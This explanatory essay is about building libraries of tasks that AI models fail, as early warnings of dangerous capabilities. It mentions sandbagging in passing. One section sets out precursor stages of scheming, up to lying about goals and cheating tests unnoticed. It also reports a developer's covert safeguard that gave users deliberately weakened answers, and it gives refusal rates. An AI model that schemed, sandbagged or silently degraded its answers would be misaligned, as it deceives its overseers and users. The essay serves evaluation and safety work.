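# Using tasks that AI models fail as early warnings of dangerous capabilities

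## What a failed task can and cannot show

Before an AI model is released, its developers and outside testers check it for dangerous capabilities, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network unaided. Testing the dangerous act itself is usually unsafe or illegal, so testers give the model easier or harmless tasks that share some of the act's difficulty. An organisation can also keep a library of tasks that all current models fail and run them on every new model. The first success is a warning that a dangerous capability may be near, ideally while there is still time to strengthen the safeguards.

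Everything depends on what a failure means, which is easiest to see in an example where nothing dangerous is at stake.

### One test and three generations of models

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player, human or AI, sees a grid of coloured squares and a few allowed actions, but gets no instructions and must work out by trial and error what the game is and how to win it. Each game is a task, and the games together with the rules for running and scoring them make up a test. The simplest score for a test is the pass rate, the share of tasks (or of attempts) at which a model succeeds. ARC-AGI-3 uses a stricter score, in which a model gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than people playing the game for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness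 Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

In May 2026, the leading models scored under 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 test, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to explain why. Most often, a model noticed what an action did, such as a button rotating an object, but never worked out what the rotation was for. Models also mistook the games for Tetris or Breakout and wasted moves following the wrong rules. At that point the test had a lot of headroom, meaning a large gap between what models could do and what its hardest tasks required.

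The next generation, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8% in July. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% when the foundation ran it in the same way as the earlier models, and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

A test is saturated when scores are so high, such as 99.9%, that a better model has almost no room to score higher. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation more exactly, requiring that the top models be statistically indistinguishable from one another and score near the test's ceiling. A test on which the top models all score similarly low is therefore not saturated, and low scores are the right starting point for a test used as an alarm. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from that starting point to the ceiling in about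 six months.

How well a model does on a task can depend heavily on its harness, the software that controls what tools the model has and what it remembers from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on this benchmark. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, Sol's score on the publicly available games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Zeng and colleagues raised it to 95.35% on those games with a harness that made the model write each game's rules as a program and check them against what happened.

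Some of that gain is due to the people who designed the harness, who could also study the public games while they worked. Still, concluding from the July score that Sol could not master unfamiliar games would have been a serious mistake. If the task had been dangerous, the need for a clever harness would have been little reassurance, because an attacker can build one too.

### Ruling out and noticing a change

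People draw two different conclusions from a failed task. The first, called ruling out, is that the model currently lacks the dangerous capability, so its developer can release it. The second is that, since models fail the task now, a later success would mean something has changed.

OpenAI's discovery undermined the first kind of conclusion about Sol but left the second mostly intact. GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra all played under the same handicap in the standard harness, so the climb from 0.43% to 7.8% to 62.7% still reflects a real difference between the models. Comparing scores across harnesses does not work. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that these results come from two different tests. With OpenAI's adapter and its reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points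 more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

Testers need the best harness anyone could plausibly build to rule out an ability, but comparing models over time requires a harness that stays the same. ARC Prize ran Astra with both kinds, and testers using a library for both purposes have to do the same. A fixed but clumsy harness also delays the warning, because models gain the ability before they first succeed at the task with that harness.

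In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that early warning requires measuring a model's best-case performance, whereas ordinary tests report an average. They had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which it did with one avoidable human intervention. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was for development. A single run can't show how reliable the agent is, but this one was enough for the researchers to warn Apple, four weeks before going public, that automated submissions might soon arrive in bulk.

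### From failing a step to lacking the capability

Suppose a dangerous act requires a particular step, such as finding out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. A model that cannot do this step cannot carry out the act, so a failure can in principle show that the model is incapable of it. A success cannot show that the model is capable of the act, because there may be many other obstacles.

Developers build formal arguments on this pattern. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) moves from a risk model (who might do what harm, and how) to proxy tasks that stand in for the steps, and then to tests. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument and lists its conditions. The people looking for dangerous strategies must be about as good at finding them as the model's users and the model itself. The model must still fail the proxy tasks after training aimed specifically at them,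 and that training must reliably bring out any ability the model has. The model must also keep failing as it learns or as people modify it while it is in use.

Most of this comes down to two assumptions: that the act truly requires S, and that the test got the model's best performance. A little probability shows how much hangs on them. Let *m* be the chance that a model which could carry out the dangerous act nevertheless fails the test, and *h* the chance that a model which could not carry it out fails. Then

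odds of danger after a failure = odds before × (*m* ÷ *h*)

Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that 80% of harmless models (*h*) and 5% of dangerous ones (*m*) would fail S. A failure then lowers the chance to about 0.7%. A pass raises it to about 35%, which is good reason to look harder but far from proof. If *m* is 50%, a failure lowers the chance only to about 6.5%, and the test was hardly worth running. Both assumptions affect *m*. If there is a way round S, some models will fail it and still be dangerous. If the testers used a poor harness, some dangerous models will fail a step they could have done.

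There is evidence that *m* can be large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a cybersecurity test on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common class of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Kapoor and colleagues mention agents that stop at a CAPTCHA or hit a limit on how often they may call a service. A model might also fail on purpose because it recognises the test, which researchers call sandbagging.

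Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. In October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* called this "a commonplace". The paper does describe one kind of failure that no prompting can fix. A system that cannot perceive the difference between two inputs has to answer both in the same way. But earlier work that the paper builds on concluded that a judge comparing perceptions can only certify that they differ, not that they are the same. A tester would therefore struggle to prove that a given failure is of this kind.

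Barnett and Thiergart are right that failed tasks can't set an upper bound on a model's abilities, if an upper bound means certainty. But decisions about releasing a model are rarely made with certainty, and a failure is still evidence when testers have made a serious effort to get the model to succeed. This is consistent with their argument when the danger is human misuse, because testers then only have to be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers currently are. Failure is weaker evidence when the danger is a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester found.

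Successes can mislead too. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what its clicks did. That level happened to be solvable without the real rule, but the second level required it, and the model failed. A model can also pass a task because it remembers a similar one from its training data.

Using failed tasks as early warnings also assumes that models acquire the easier ability some time before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this assumption could fail. The gap may be narrower than expected, so that a model crosses it between one round of tests and the next. Or both abilities may arrive together, for instance because a single improvement in method produces both, which leaves no warning period. This can happen even if the dangerous ability requires the easier one, because that requirement only rules out the dangerous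 ability arriving first.

### Where the idea came from

Testing for dangerous capabilities became an organised activity in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn attention to the field. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes several new initiatives that year to create such tests or require them. The first major discussion of thresholds fixed in advance came late in 2023, with promises to have particular safeguards ready by the time a model crossed them. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop these ideas, wrote in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that most tests then in use set the model "a strictly easier task" than the dangerous one. A poor result could therefore support the case that the model was not dangerous, which is the argument from step S.

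In March 2024 METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, published an example protocol for such testing, which it offered only as "a conservative early warning". The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person. Tasks at the lowest level take a few minutes, those at the highest take 64 to 256 hours, and each level covers tasks four times as long as the one below. Testers add up the model's success rates at each level to get a number *L*, then convert it into hours as 4^*L* ÷ 60. A model that succeeds at 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks on the first five levels, and at none above, has an *L* of about 3.3 and a score of 1.7 hours.

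METR also said that the model's computing budget for a task should be at least twice what human labour for the same task would cost, and that somebody should read the record of each imperfect run to make sure that a fault in the task or the software was not to blame. If the score was below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that using the model, releasing it, or building a successor with up to four times the effective computing power would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. If the score reached a threshold of concern, METR's usual advice was to pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. METR acknowledged that a developer under commercial pressure could shape the new tests to get the answer it wanted.

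The 2024 tasks had two other limits that matter to anyone copying the design. METR itself said they were not closely tied to particular threats. They measured something like general professional competence at engineering and research, so failing them was only weak evidence that a model was harmless. METR also thought early saturation was "fairly unlikely", but by 2026 Kapoor and colleagues listed its time-horizon test among those that already had a successor.

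### Tripwires and limit evaluations

Karnofsky's *Sketch* starts from the other end, with the danger. A tripwire capability is one that people define in advance and whose arrival obliges a developer to have stronger safeguards in place, delaying the model if necessary. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published thresholds of this sort by then, without explaining how they had arrived at them. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, proposed five criteria for choosing one:

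- There is a plausible account of how a widely available model with the capability would endanger society.
- Bringing the risk down could take difficult safeguards. If a quick fix would do, nobody needs an elaborate commitment made years ahead.
- The potential damage is very high: a real chance of more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is definite enough to guide the design of a test.
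- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

The fourth criterion leads to his most useful proposal: pair every tripwire with a limit evaluation, the hardest capability test that anyone could feasibly run and use to make a decision. For advice on weapons, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through an entire safe laboratory task that is as difficult as making the weapon.

His reason is that easy tests lose their value as models improve. While a model does badly on biology questions, almost everyone can agree that it is far from being able to direct the making of a weapon. Once it answers them well, the result no longer shows whether the model is dangerous, and if the tripwire is vaguely worded, people can argue about what a harder test should contain. A limit evaluation sets the level of difficulty in advance. It also helps a team choose cheaper tests, because the team can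 use any task that it can show to be a prerequisite for the limit evaluation. If a model fails such a task, that is evidence that it would also fail the limit evaluation, and so that it lacks the tripwire capability.

A model that passes the limit evaluation might still be harmless in the real world, where conditions are messier than in a controlled test, but no practical test remains that could show this. Karnofsky concludes that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and put the costly safeguards in place.

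He had in mind tests that somebody could run within a year or so, but models went from scoring almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 to the maximum in half that time. A team that waits until models start to pass the cheap tasks before designing its limit evaluation may well finish too late.

### Six requirements

A library of failed tasks can serve as a warning system if it meets six requirements:

1. **Real danger, genuine failures:** each task has a clear link to a dangerous capability, and models fail it because they lack the ability.
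2. **Headroom:** the hardest tasks lie far enough beyond current models to stay informative for several generations.
3. **Strong elicitation:** testers put serious work into prompts, tools, computing budget and training to get each model's best performance.
4. **An alarm set in advance:** the organisation decides before testing which result triggers a response, and what the response is.
5. **Protection from contamination:** neither the tasks nor their answers reach a model before or during the test.
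6. **Early results:** the warning comes while people can still act on it.

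## Choosing the tasks and checking that the failures are real

Tasks that AI models fail are easy to collect, but most would be worthless as warnings, either because they are unrelated to any danger or because the model was capable of the task and failed for another reason. Confirming that a model really can't do a task takes a lot of work, so a team building a library should first check that success on the task would worry somebody.

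### From a threat to a task

Large AI developers usually begin with a risk model, or threat scenario. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, experts then look for bottlenecks, the steps in the scenario that stop most people today. Testers write a harmless stand-in task for each bottleneck.

For biological weapons, one suspected bottleneck is hands-on laboratory skill, since someone can read every relevant paper and still ruin the experiment. Karnofsky's suggested test, in which a model guides an amateur through safe laboratory work, is a stand-in for dangerous work that needs this skill. In an attack on a company's network, the bottleneck might be getting from the first hijacked computer to the one that holds the valuable data. Testers can build a practice network for this that contains no real data or systems.

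Developers also watch for models that can do AI research by themselves, because such models could speed up progress faster than anyone can prepare safeguards. Testers can use real research as the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors, who graded the results like conference submissions, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. A task like this suits a library well because it is closely tied to the danger and its answer is not on the web.

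Experts can also pick the wrong bottleneck. Many agree that thinking up a new biological threat is a bottleneck, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that a model that fails at this may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. Two models with different strengths might together get past a bottleneck that stops each of them alone. Barnett and Thiergart add that a stand-in task may be too narrow, and that a model with more freedom could find an approach the testers never considered. A simple precaution is to ask several experts to plan a route through the scenario that avoids the supposed bottleneck.

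A model that has cleared the last bottleneck is already dangerous, so an early warning has to come from a precursor task, an easier task that a model must be able to do before it can do the dangerous one. Pistillo and Stix (2024) developed this idea in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They define a precursor as a "but for" skill, one without which the act is impossible. Their example is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief must be able to open locks, which takes skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work. Before that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

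In *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research arrange precursors in zones that lead up to a red line, the point where the risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Each skill depends on skills in earlier zones. They sketch the zones for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model can first reason about itself and achieve goals, then reason about the people who oversee it, and then about why it would do better if they did not know its goals. Closer to the red line, it can lie about its goals and abilities, then do so under strong oversight, and finally cheat its tests without anyone noticing. Pistillo and Stix recommend that developers tell government AI safety institutes about each precursor as soon as a model shows it.

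A library needs tasks from the middle of such a scale, because models mastered the earliest zones long ago and a success in the last one comes too late to serve as a warning. Testers can also check whether later skills depend on earlier ones, as the scale implies. If a model passes a task from a late zone but fails an earlier task that supposedly tests a prerequisite, then either the earlier skill is unnecessary or the earlier task is faulty.

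In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposed that standards bodies agree on one list of precursors for the whole industry, and he acknowledged several objections. People may not understand AI capabilities well enough to make an accurate list, and experts may never agree on one. An international standard also takes about three years to develop, and the models will have changed by then. He replied that developers could start with the parts they agree on. An organisation building its own library avoids most of these difficulties because it can revise its list whenever it likes. But the list will still be incomplete, and the organisation will get no warning if a model reaches a dangerous capability by a route that isn't on it.

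### Does passing the stand-in predict real help?

The best evidence on this comes from biology. By 2025, leading models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, which suggested that they could turn beginners into competent experimenters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 beginners in a real laboratory.

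The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models, but no laboratory instruction beyond safety. The five tasks were harmless but together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were told only the goal of each task and had to work out what materials to request and what to do with them. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

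Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 small steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. Pooling the results, they estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, though the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI lowers the success rate, to 2.62.

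Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the written-test and laboratory results. First, experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and the AI group requested the right materials no more often than the other group. Second, the participants may have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with AI never gave a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which is unsurprising for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

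The trial tested 2025 models used by beginners that year, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also showed that specialists can badly misjudge a bottleneck. More than half of the beginners with only the internet managed to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Assembling DNA and producing the virus turned out much harder than expected. A library builder who relies on expert opinion alone could easily choose the wrong step, so it is worth first watching a few beginners attempt the step without AI.

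The written tests measured whether a model could answer experts' questions, but people mistakenly read the scores as a forecast of what a beginner could do with the model's help. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues that people should read AI safety tests as scientists read experiments, by asking what the test measured and which claims the measurement supports. A model that picks the right answer from a list might not be able to produce it without the list. A model that spots errors planted in a published laboratory procedure has not shown that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. Library builders can apply this by writing down, before anyone runs a task, exactly what a success would show.

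Written tests can still serve as precursor tasks, since a model presumably has to know the answers before it can coach anyone. For longer tasks, Hong's 22 steps suggest recording how far a model gets as well as whether it finishes, since models may start getting further before any of them finishes.

Newer trials look more worrying, although they measured something different. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model released to a few trusted partners in June, describes an exercise with six biologists. Each worked with a skilled user of the model and had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But there were only six teams, the biologists had doctorates and expert help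 with the model, and they only had to write a plan, not make it work in a laboratory.

No organisation can run an eight-week trial on every new model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using occasional realistic trials to learn which scores on cheaper tests correlate with real help. Those trials would link the pass rates in a task library to real help, which the pass rates alone don't measure.

### Faults in the task and the grading

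Once the team has decided a task is worth using, it has to find out why models fail it. The simplest possibility is that the task is broken.

Even famous tests contain many mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was for years a standard measure of what AI models know. They estimated that 6.49% of the questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer key or unclear wording. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

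An error rate of 6.5% may be tolerable when the aim is to rank models, but it is much more serious in a library of failures, because selecting failures keeps the broken tasks and removes most of the good ones. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 65 are broken, and a model fails all the broken questions but answers 90% of the sound ones correctly. It also fails about 94 sound questions, so broken questions account for 41% of its failures. If the model improves to 95% on the sound questions, that share rises to 58%. A question with a wrong answer key also looks ideal for the library, because no model ever passes it.

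The surest check is to have a qualified person who has never seen the task solve it with the same instructions, files and tools as the model. If that person fails or gives an answer that differs from the key, the team should find out why before including the task. The team should also test the grading software on answers that experts know are correct, including a few that reach the goal in an unusual way.

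Long answers need a judge, often another AI model. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with three human experts on chemical and biological questions. The judge ranked the results in roughly the same order as the experts, but its scores were higher. On a 100-point scale, it gave 23.8 more points for how well models resisted pressure to help and 18.4 more for how usable their harmful answers were. Such a judge can still compare models, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether an answer clears a fixed pass mark, because a judge that scores too high passes answers that should fail, and one that scores too low does the reverse.

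Evaluators have to read the record of a run to check whether faulty tools caused the failure, as METR advised in 2024. Kirgis and colleagues read their records and described how the agents went wrong. The agents tested their ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents finished with more than half their budget unspent, so a lack of money was not the problem, although a weak prompt might have been.

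Both agents had run Claude Opus 4.8 in the same harness, so the harness could still have caused the failures. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the harness made for it, and nearly all the same failures appeared. This is good evidence that the failures were real, though it would be stronger if the graders had not known that an AI wrote the papers.

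### Refusals and hidden safeguards

A model can also fail a task because it refuses to try or because its developer's safeguards block it. This happens most in the areas a library covers, because a good stand-in for a dangerous act resembles the act closely enough to trigger a safety filter.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general use. Separate programs called classifiers screen each request for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's apps send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The programming interface that most testers use returns a refusal instead, unless the tester has turned on the same rerouting.

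*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the trouble this caused. The testing firm Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the two models' combined score was 93.18%, which ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th, but many of those failures were false. Testers on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, reported separately on the tasks Fable 5 had handled alone. That result avoids both problems, but it covers only tasks that triggered no filter, which are the least useful ones for a warning system.

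Blocking can also vary with the harness, the software around the model. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on one set of biology tasks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in one harness and 16.8% in another. A team that changed harness between two rounds of tests could mistake a change in refusals for a change in ability.

All of these blocks leave a trace, but Fable 5 was also released with a safeguard that was meant to leave none, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). When a user sought help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the 319-page system card. It wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers who might have weaker safeguards,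 and expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's launch announcement listed the visible safeguards but not this one. It also argued that users cannot report mistaken blocks they never see, so the classifier would have little chance to improve and its scope could widen unnoticed.

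Testers had even more reason to object. If a tester had given Fable 5 a task on training a large model, to see whether it could automate AI research, the model might have produced plausible, mediocre work, and the tester would have recorded a failure. The tester would have seen no refusal or error message, and running the task again would have given the same result. The 0.03% figure understates the problem for testers, because hardly any ordinary users build systems for training frontier models, but a library of AI research tasks might contain little else.

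Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests, which let Anthropic release the model sooner. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said it would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give a reason for each refusal through the API.

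The argument for secrecy is somewhat persuasive, because automated attacks improve by learning which attempts a safeguard blocks. But hiding a safeguard from attackers also hides it from outside testers, who knew about this one only because Anthropic disclosed it. A team that tests through an ordinary customer account should ask the developer to state in writing which safeguards apply to that account. Otherwise, the team cannot be sure whether a failure in a sensitive area comes from the model's limits or from a hidden safeguard.

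Testing a version without the safeguards is better still. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for this purpose, and Anthropic used one for many of its biological tests of Mythos 5. Even that version considered refusing or holding back on a small fraction of biology tasks, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

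A warning system has to allow for safeguards failing and for someone stealing the model, so it needs scores measured without safeguards. Anthropic thought that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that these scores describe a model the public cannot use, which matters to a customer choosing a product.

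Testers with only ordinary access can at least separate blocked runs from failures. In tests of 12 commercial models, Jin and colleagues distinguished requests that a provider's filter silently dropped from refusals that the model wrote. Silent drops reached rates as high as 78.6%. A library should record these runs as missing results. If most of a task's runs are missing, the results don't yet show that the model lacks the ability.

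### Failures that were bad luck

All these checks can miss one kind of false failure. A model's outputs are partly random, so a model that can do a task one time in ten will usually fail it on the first try, and the task then enters the library as something the model cannot do.

A model's score on tasks chosen because it failed them can rise from zero even if the model hasn't improved. For example, a team might start with 1,000 candidate tasks, where half are impossible for the model and it passes each of the others 10% of the time. If the team tries every task once and keeps the failures, it will keep all 500 impossible tasks and, on average, 450 of the possible ones. If somebody then runs the same model again, it will pass about 45 of those 950 tasks, or 4.7%.

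Demanding more failures before admitting a task reduces the effect. If the model passes each possible task with probability *p*, and the team keeps only tasks that it failed *n* times out of *n*, the expected pass rate on a rerun is

*p*(1 − *p*)^*n* ÷ (1 + (1 − *p*)^*n*)

| Failures required per task | Impossible tasks kept | Possible tasks kept, on average | Pass rate of the same model on a rerun |
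|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 450 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 500 | 174 | 2.6% |
| 30 | 500 | 21 | 0.4% |

Small percentages matter here because the team treats even rare successes on the library's tasks as significant. If the team randomly draws 100 tasks that the model failed once, the unchanged model has a 99% chance of passing at least one on a rerun. Even if it has failed each task 30 times, the chance is about one in three, which is a reason not to raise an alarm over a single success.

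The team can correct for this by rerunning the old model alongside the new one, with the same harness and the same number of fresh attempts. If the new model passes 6% and the old one 4.7%, the improvement is 1.3 points. Comparing the new model with the original failures, which count as 0%, would have shown an improvement of 6 points. Because developers retire old models, the team should also run a fresh batch of attempts with the current model as soon as it has chosen its tasks, and keep the results as a baseline.

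Rerunning does not help if the new model comes from a different family with different strengths. Suppose models A and B can each reliably do half of the 1,000 tasks, but their strengths are unrelated. If the team builds its library from the 500 tasks that A fails, B will pass about 250 of them and look far better than A, although the two are equally capable. Selecting tasks that every leading model fails makes this less likely, but a new model with unusual strengths can still look like a large advance.

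No number of failures can prove that a task is impossible for a model, but repeated failures do put an upper limit on its plausible success rate. If the true chance of success is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit, which is close to 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large. After 30 straight failures the limit is nearly 10%, and getting it down to 1% takes about 300.

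This rule assumes that the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions, so it does not cover what a better prompt or harness might achieve. It also applies only to a single task that the team picked in advance. In the example above, 21 tasks with a true success rate of 10% had no successes in 30 attempts because there were 500 such tasks.

Attackers who can recognise a working result can retry too. If a task has a 10% success rate, 30 attempts give them a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

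Thirty attempts at a short question cost very little, but thirty attempts at a research question would cost up to $90,000 in model use at the budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed. Experts would then have to grade 30 papers. For tasks this long, a team may have only two runs, and two failures leave an upper limit of 78% on the model's success rate, so the team has to rely on how the model failed. An agent that abandoned its best ideas on the first day will probably do so again, but one that made a single mistake near the end might well succeed on the next attempt.

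## Making the tasks hard enough to last

A task that every model fails today gives no warning next year if the next few models all find it easy. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months, and some tests take longer than that to build. So before a team decides how hard its tasks must be, it has to decide how long the task library should last and have one scale for measuring both task difficulty and model ability.

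### Measuring difficulty in human hours

Researchers usually measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human expert hours, that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the model will get. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a type of average on which one very slow person has little effect. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

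log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log2(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *a* is higher for more capable models, and *b* sets how fast *p* falls as tasks get longer. *p* is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*a* ÷ *b*).

People often misread time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who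 knew the code would be faster. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### From hours to months

If the hardest tasks in a library take people 160 hours and the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, the library has tenfold headroom. How long that lasts depends on how fast horizons grow. So far they have grown exponentially, which makes it natural to count headroom in doublings:

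months left = doubling time × log2(hardest task length ÷ current horizon)

A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months the library lasts about 12 months. By then the best model would succeed at the hardest tasks half the time.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, attributes the doubling time of 3.6 months to METR's latest update, in November 2026. Earlier estimates vary with the years and tasks they include. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate for the years since 2019 stayed the same, but its estimate of growth since 2023 became about 20% faster.

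| Period | Doubling time | How long tenfold headroom lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (January 2026 estimate) | 197 days | 21 months |
| Since 2023 (January 2026 estimate) | 131 days | 14 months |
| Since 2024 (January 2026 estimate) | 89 days | 10 months |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 12 months |

A team that planned with the long-run average instead of the fastest estimate would expect its task library to last about twice as long. The fastest estimate is safer to plan with, because running out of tasks early means missing a warning.

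The time in the formula also runs from when the team sets the difficulty, well before anyone can use the tasks. If writing, checking and trying out the tasks takes six months, half of the 12 months will have passed before the first real test. To use the tasks for a full year, the team needs 18 months of headroom, or five doublings. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, that means tasks of 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

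The 16-hour figure is already out of date. Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. With a horizon of 40 hours, 160-hour tasks last about seven months before models can do them, so a team that takes six months to build them gets about one month of use.

A task library becomes less useful gradually as models improve. Suppose the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A model that passes half of 16-hour tasks then has odds of one to ten on 160-hour tasks, so it would already pass about 9% of them. That helps with early warning, because the first successes come long before the model passes half the tasks. But a new batch of very long tasks will probably contain a few that current models can already do, and testers have to find and remove those.

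### How METR ran out of hard tasks

METR's task suite shows how quickly tasks can become too easy to measure new models. Most of the tasks it used to measure its first time horizons took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and removed some that were confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

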